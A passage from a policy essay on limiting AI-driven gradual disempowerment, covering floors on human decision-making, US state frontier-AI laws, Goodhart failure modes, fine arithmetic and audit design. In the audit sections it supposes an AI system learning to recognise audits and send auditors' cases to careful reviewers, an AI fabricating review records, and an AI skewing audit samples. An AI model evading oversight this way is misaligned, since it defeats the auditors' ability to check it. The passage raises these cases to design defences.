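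A floor that firms partly evade can also be worth having as a stopgap. If the human share of decisions is falling from 60 percent by three points a year, it reaches 45 percent in five years. If the floor slows the fall to one point a year, that takes 15 years. Kulveit and colleagues say such limits may be important steps toward more robust solutions. They list work that could be done in the meantime, including faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent, better forecasting, and institutions that keep serving people even when those institutions no longer need people's work. But they also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so the extra ten years would give time for research that may not succeed.

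A limit's effect also depends on how long people expect it to last. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task, which makes the takeover more likely. Few students will spend six years training as radiologists if they believe the requirement for human radiologists will end in four. A floor that comes up for renewal every few years is easier to correct, but lawmakers would have to protect at least some roles long enough to make training for them worthwhile.

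### What three state laws could carry

No American state sets a floor on human influence, but three have laws that could implement parts of one: California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three as sharing one template. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

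| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
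| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of large owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum human decisions, labor share or human control | No | No | No |

The main duties under these laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bank or hospital that lets such a model make all its decisions has no duties under them. A regulator could use the laws to learn how far AI companies have automated their own work, but not to track automation elsewhere.

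The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any incident if ten thousand firms each lawfully automated a few decisions. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Conduct without meaningful human oversight counts as a cause only if it is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

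Even so, the safety frameworks could include some of the measures. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, develop a standard for reporting how far companies have handed over review and decision-making to AI. Companies could then publish this information in the documents that California and New York already require, or disclose it confidentially to the government. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company wrote into its framework that only humans may approve a new model, or that its reviewers must catch 60 percent of seeded flaws, failing to comply would be illegal. In Illinois, an outside auditor with access to the unredacted documents would have to check whether the company had complied.

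But a company chooses what to promise in its framework, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A floor that the regulated company can lower before disclosing the change gives people little protection, although the published justification would show that the company had lowered it.

New York's law leaves the most room for an indicator. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to request decision shares or the results of seeded-flaw tests from developers, though a company might object that these have too little to do with catastrophic risk. The power covers reporting, so a binding minimum would probably need a new law.

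The New York and Illinois ownership rules would reveal little about who controls a developer. A private company has to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, but a publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50 percent or more, so one with no owner that large would file an empty list. The listed owners can also be other companies, and neither law requires the developer to disclose whether a person makes the decisions at the top of the ownership chain.

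New York's law is better designed to prevent leakage. It covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas while still serving customers in New York. A law on human decisions could copy this wording and extend it to the firms that use the models. Cities would have less freedom to experiment, since Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city council in either state could still bar its staff from leaving certain city decisions to AI, such as evictions from public housing.

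## Detecting gaming and making it unprofitable

Once a company is required to meet a floor, it gains by reporting a high figure, whether or not its people have any influence. Its owners might relabel profit as salary, or pay a nominee director to sign for somebody else. A regulator can catch some of this and make the rest unprofitable. But an indicator can stop tracking human influence even when nobody cheats, and fines don't prevent that.

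### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, picking the highest values of M also favors large positive errors. For example, suppose companies' true levels of human influence follow a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the decision share measures them with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 10. Companies that score 70 then have a true level of only 60 on average. A regulator who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them, in this case by halving each company's measured distance from the average.

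A few enormous errors make the problem much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, under which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A decision share can't exceed 100 percent, which limits its errors, but a raw count of human decisions has no such limit. If a company reports a thousand times as many human decisions as its rivals, it is probably counting trivial actions, such as mouse clicks, as decisions.

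In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a model to a narrow range of data, or because the world works differently beyond some point. Among countries with a labor share between 50 and 65 percent, employers might well need workers more where the share is higher. But a village of subsistence farmers with hardly any tools has a labor share close to 100 percent, and the farmers have little influence over anything beyond their fields. A government that pushed the share toward 100 percent could therefore not rely on the relationship observed between 50 and 65 percent.

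Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone builds so many windmills in a windy area that they change the wind. A measure of human control of capital could fail in the same way. People who own large stakes in companies often direct them too, partly because people who want to run companies buy stakes in them. If a government gave every citizen an equal number of shares, human ownership would rise, but most of the new owners would not want to run companies.

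In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A regulator might treat overrides as a sign of effective review and reward companies whenever a reviewer overrides an AI system. A company could then set its AI to make one obvious mistake in every 20 cases for reviewers to correct. Companies can also exploit a measure that carries no reward. If a regulator inspects only companies with low decision shares, a bank can automate its riskiest lending in a division where many trivial human decisions keep the share high.

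Of the four forms, only adversarial failures count as gaming, so only they respond to fines.

### Old correlations under a new rule

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data may not survive a change of policy, because they partly reflect how people responded to the old policy. This is called the Lucas critique. Suppose that, in past data, insurers whose staff reviewed ten percentage points more of their claims also corrected two points more of their wrong denials. Those insurers chose which claims to review, presumably ones where a person was likely to help. If a floor required more review, other insurers would add whichever reviews were cheapest, and reviewing another ten points of claims might not correct any wrong denials.

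The European Union's limits on government deficits show such a change in real data. Countries that wanted to share the euro agreed to keep their yearly deficits within 3 percent of GDP and their debt within 60 percent, and the deficit limit received most of the attention. In principle, a government's debt grows each year by the amount of its deficit. In practice there is a remainder, the stock-flow adjustment:

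S = (change in debt) − (deficit)

Some of this remainder comes from exchange rates and the timing of payments, and that part should roughly cancel out over the years. But a government can also use the remainder to hide spending. If it borrows €1 billion to cover a state railway's losses, recording the payment as a subsidy adds €1 billion to both the deficit and the debt, while recording it as a purchase of railway shares adds €1 billion only to the debt.

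*What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) compares 15 EU countries before and after the Stability and Growth Pact, which enforced the deficit limit from 1998. The correlation between deficits and stock-flow adjustments was −0.03 from 1980 to 1997, so an official with only that data would have had no reason to expect the change that followed. From 1998 to 2003, the correlation was −0.53, so lower reported deficits tended to go with more borrowing that the deficits did not explain. In the paper's main regression, each extra percentage point of GDP in stock-flow adjustments went with a deficit about a quarter of a point lower.

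Some stock-flow adjustments have an innocent explanation. A government with a budget surplus may buy assets instead of repaying debt, as Finland did. But the result held when von Hagen and Wolff left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg. The rule also did some good. In one version of their analysis, the yearly growth in debt, apart from these adjustments, slowed by almost three percentage points of GDP after the pact began, although other changes in those years may have contributed. A floor on human influence could likewise do some good while companies evade part of it. To find out how much, a regulator would have to keep measuring influence directly after the floor took effect, for instance with seeded-flaw tests, instead of relying on a correlation found beforehand.

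### How large a fine has to be

A company that has to raise its indicator by one point can do so for real, at cost c, or fake the point, at cost k. If the regulator detects a fake with probability p and then charges a fine f, faking is the cheaper choice when

k + pf < c

The fine must therefore be at least (c − k)/p. If a real point costs $10 million, a fake one costs $1 million and the regulator detects one fake in ten, the fine must be at least $90 million.

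| Situation | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| As above | $90 million |
| The regulator detects half of all fakes | $18 million |
| Faking costs $5 million | $50 million |
| Real compliance costs $20 million | $190 million |
| Auditors also wrongly convict 2% of honest companies | $112.5 million |

In the last row, an honest company can be fined by mistake, so the fine has to be larger to deter gaming equally well. Each honest company would also lose an average of $2.25 million to mistaken fines. Large fines are therefore safest for conduct that auditors rarely misjudge, such as inventing reviewers, and much riskier where an honest company might have counted differently.

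New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. In the example, that fine would bring the average cost of faking compliance to $1.1 million, while real compliance would cost $10 million. Even if faking were always detected, it would cost only $2 million. The act sets no floor on human influence, but if a legislature copied its fines to enforce one, faking would still be much cheaper than complying.

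Von Hagen and Wolff test a model by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti that has the same two forces. Governments are less likely to use accounting tricks when being caught would hurt them more, and more likely to use them when the rule is harder to obey. Cutting a deficit hurts most in a recession and, as the model predicts, stock-flow adjustments were most strongly linked to the part of the deficit that came from the business cycle. With a floor on human influence, real compliance becomes more expensive as AI improves, so a fine fixed in dollars deters less each year. A legislature could instead set the fine at a multiple of what the company saved by faking compliance. If one fake in ten were detected, the multiple would have to be ten.

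Fines are also limited by what a company can pay, and a company worth $50 million can't pay $90 million. Regulators can add other penalties. If a company that is caught must also buy the real point, the fine in the example can drop to $80 million. A regulator could also withdraw the company's permission to automate that kind of decision, which would cost the company most where automation saves the most money.

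### How automatic monitors changed China's air data

Cheating is harder when the people judged by a number can't edit it. In China, local officials used to collect air-pollution readings and pass them on to the central government, which considered environmental results in promotions. The officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Starting in 2012, the central government had monitoring stations send it their readings automatically, in real time.

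*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding. It compared readings just before and just after the switch at each of 654 stations in 123 cities, which automated on different dates. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometers across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average level after automation.

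The air had not become dirtier, since a satellite measure of particles in the atmosphere showed no jump at the switch. The stations also measured PM10 with the same equipment as before. The jump in reported PM10 was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among cities that waited until the official deadline, which suggests that it didn't come from cities picking convenient dates.

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to have hidden more pollution. The American Economic Association's summary of the research describes the manipulation as widespread rather than concentrated in a few cities, though officials may have reported honestly in many of the cities without a significant jump.

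Officials seem to have falsified mainly the PM10 readings. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent at the switch, and sulfur dioxide showed no significant change. Officials had little to gain by hiding these two gases, because PM10 alone determined the official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. A regulator could look for the same pattern in companies by checking whether the indicator with a floor improves while related measures without one stay the same.

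Automatic reporting would be useful for the decision share too. If a bank's software sent the regulator a record of each review as it happened, managers couldn't drop the worst days at the end of the quarter. But a review log is a less direct measure than a dust monitor, because it records only that somebody clicked a button. Chinese media have reported people gaming even dust monitors by spraying water in front of them, although Greenstone and colleagues think this may be less common than misreporting. A reviewer could similarly game the log by leaving each file open for ten minutes while doing something else.

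Cheating can also shift to another indicator. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* links the same automatic monitors to a conflict between environmental policy and honest corporate accounting. A regulator who secures one indicator should therefore expect more pressure to manipulate the others.

### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York has required employers who notify the state of a mass layoff to indicate, by checkbox, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology if it did. About a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*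 (Giella, 2026) still reported no such notice on December 3.

Across the United States, by contrast, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. Giella takes this figure from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The total was 54,694 in the same period of 2025, when employers filed most of the New York notices that Government Technology counted.

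The zero may be partly true. In a New York Fed survey, very few businesses in the region reported laying people off because of AI. If AI contributed to layoffs at 1 percent of employers, a group of 162 would have about a 20 percent chance of including no such employers. At 5 percent, the chance would be about one in 4,000. It is therefore believable that the employers reported truthfully only if such layoffs were rare.

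The national figure could be wrong in the other direction. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) noted that executives and investors were generally optimistic about AI, but that employers might be reluctant to tell the state it had eliminated jobs. A company may look efficient to investors when it attributes layoffs to AI, but saying so on a state form may only bring criticism.

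Employers also have honest reasons to leave the box empty. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the legislature never amended the layoff law to include the question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, and whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of several. "A checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance, an employment lawyer told Giella.

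The form misses jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a company doesn't replace people who leave. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would cover these too, by requiring yearly reports on jobs and hours lost to AI and on posts left unfilled because of it. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). California's governor signed a law in September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027 and, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, leaves the existing penalties unchanged.

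New York attached no fine or limit to ticking the box for layoffs caused by automation, yet no employer ticked it. If the state had capped such layoffs, employers would have had a much stronger reason to leave the box empty. Self-reports can help a regulator decide where to look, but they are a poor basis for enforcing a floor.

### Audits that companies can't prepare for

The chance of detecting a fake is the chance that an auditor visits multiplied by the chance that the auditor then finds it. If auditors visit one company in five and find half of the fakes there, they detect 10 percent of all fakes. If they found every fake on the same visits, they would detect 20 percent, and the fine needed to deter faking would halve.

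Whether auditors report what they find can depend on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, but a regulator could adopt them all.

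Unannounced visits prevent a company from complying only while it is being audited. A company that knows an audit will take place in the first week of March can hire extra reviewers for just that week. Software can detect even an unannounced test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and fully control their pollution only then. An AI system that assigns cases to reviewers might similarly learn to recognize audits and send the auditors' cases to the most careful reviewers. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing cases at random from ordinary records after the company has finished with them.

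A random sample can be small if fakes are common. When one review in 20 is fake, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though the auditor still has to recognize it. Auditors find more fakes per visit when they concentrate on suspicious companies, but some visits should remain random, because otherwise a company could avoid them by keeping its figures unremarkable.

Regulators can also prevent companies from knowing in advance which measure will count. Suppose a regulator publishes ten measures of effective review, such as time per case and the share of objections that change a decision, and picks one at random after the year has ended. A company that wants to be sure of passing has to fake all ten. If faking one point on each measure costs $1 million, as in the earlier example, the company spends $10 million. Real compliance costs the same, so the company gains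 nothing by cheating, even before any fine. This works only if real compliance improves all ten measures together and the company can't fake several with the same trick.

Keeping the measures secret would be harder to justify. People are entitled to know what the law requires of them, and the first company fined could challenge the penalty in court, which would reveal the measure. Publishing the whole list and later drawing the measures to enforce avoids most of this problem. However, a regulator that enforces a different measure each year cannot use it to follow a trend. It could follow trends with one or two fixed measures, published every year.

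Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some forms of distortion are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. Even with ten measures, companies will neglect whatever none of them covers.

### Figures that are hard to fake together

A false figure often conflicts with another one that the company doesn't control. China's new system automatically raises an alert when nearby stations report inconsistent readings, so an official who wanted to hide smog would have to alter several stations' readings at once. European governments could lower their deficits on paper, but their debts still grew. Von Hagen and Wolff used the gap between the deficit and the growth in debt, called the stock-flow adjustment, as evidence of this gaming. Under its reformed fiscal rules, the EU takes projected stock-flow adjustments into account when it sets a country's spending path.

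For example, an insurer might report that its staff gave 480,000 claims a careful review last year, at ten minutes each. That takes 80,000 hours, or 40 people working full time. If payroll records show only 12 reviewers, the insurer has either exaggerated or sent the work elsewhere. To fake the payroll too, it would have to pay wages and taxes for 28 more people, which would cost about as much as having them review the claims.

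| What a company reports | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of thousands of careful reviews | Reviewers on the payroll and the hours they worked |
| A rise in labor's share of its income | Number of employees, and how much of the rise went to owners |
| A human director in charge | How many other companies list the same director |
| No jobs lost to automation | Spending on AI, unfilled posts and statements to investors |

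A mismatch justifies an investigation but doesn't prove gaming. The insurer's 28 reviewers may be contractors on another company's payroll, and a company may spend heavily on AI because it is growing. If auditors treated every mismatch as an offense, they would punish many honest companies, and by the deterrence calculation this would make fines larger and less fair.

AI also makes consistent fakes easier to produce. A clerk would need years to invent 480,000 plausible notes about insurance claims, while an AI system could write them quickly, vary the style and add believable delays. Consistency among a company's own notes, emails and minutes would then prove very little. Auditors would have to rely more on evidence from outside the company, such as tax payments, bank transfers and customers' recollections.

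### Auditors who rely on AI

Auditors will want to use AI because nobody can read millions of review records unaided. If the auditor's software runs on the same model as the company's, it may overlook the same things. Suppose two checking tools each miss 20 percent of fakes. Only 4 percent get past both tools if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent do if the tools always make the same mistakes. Using models from different developers helps, though less so if the developers trained them on similar data.

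People at an audit agency can also lose influence over its decisions. Staff could end up approving whatever the software flags and ignoring everything else, like a clerk who signs automated purchases in batches. Any floor on human decisions should therefore also apply to the agency that enforces it. The agency could let only people decide which companies to audit and whether a company broke the law.

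People can check a large volume of AI decisions by examining a random sample, because the sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. If inspectors examine 1,000 records by hand, they can estimate the share of fake reviews to within about three percentage points, whether the company made 100,000 decisions or 50 million. At half an hour per record, this would take one person about three months. If the inspectors find many more fakes than the agency's software did, the agency knows that the software is failing.

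If only one review in 10,000 is fake, a sample of 1,000 records will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, so rare but serious abuses need a targeted search. Inspectors should draw the sample with dice or a public lottery, since an AI system that picked the records could avoid the bad ones. If the company has invented the records, a sample of them will look fine, so for some cases inspectors would have to phone the people concerned and ask whether anyone at the insurer had looked at the new medical report they sent in.

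The inspectors need checking as well. A separate body, such as a legislature's audit office, could plant false company records in the agency's work and count how many the agency's staff find with and without their software. The audit office would need some people who can still recognize a bad review without software, and it would have to pay them to practice even in years when the software did better.
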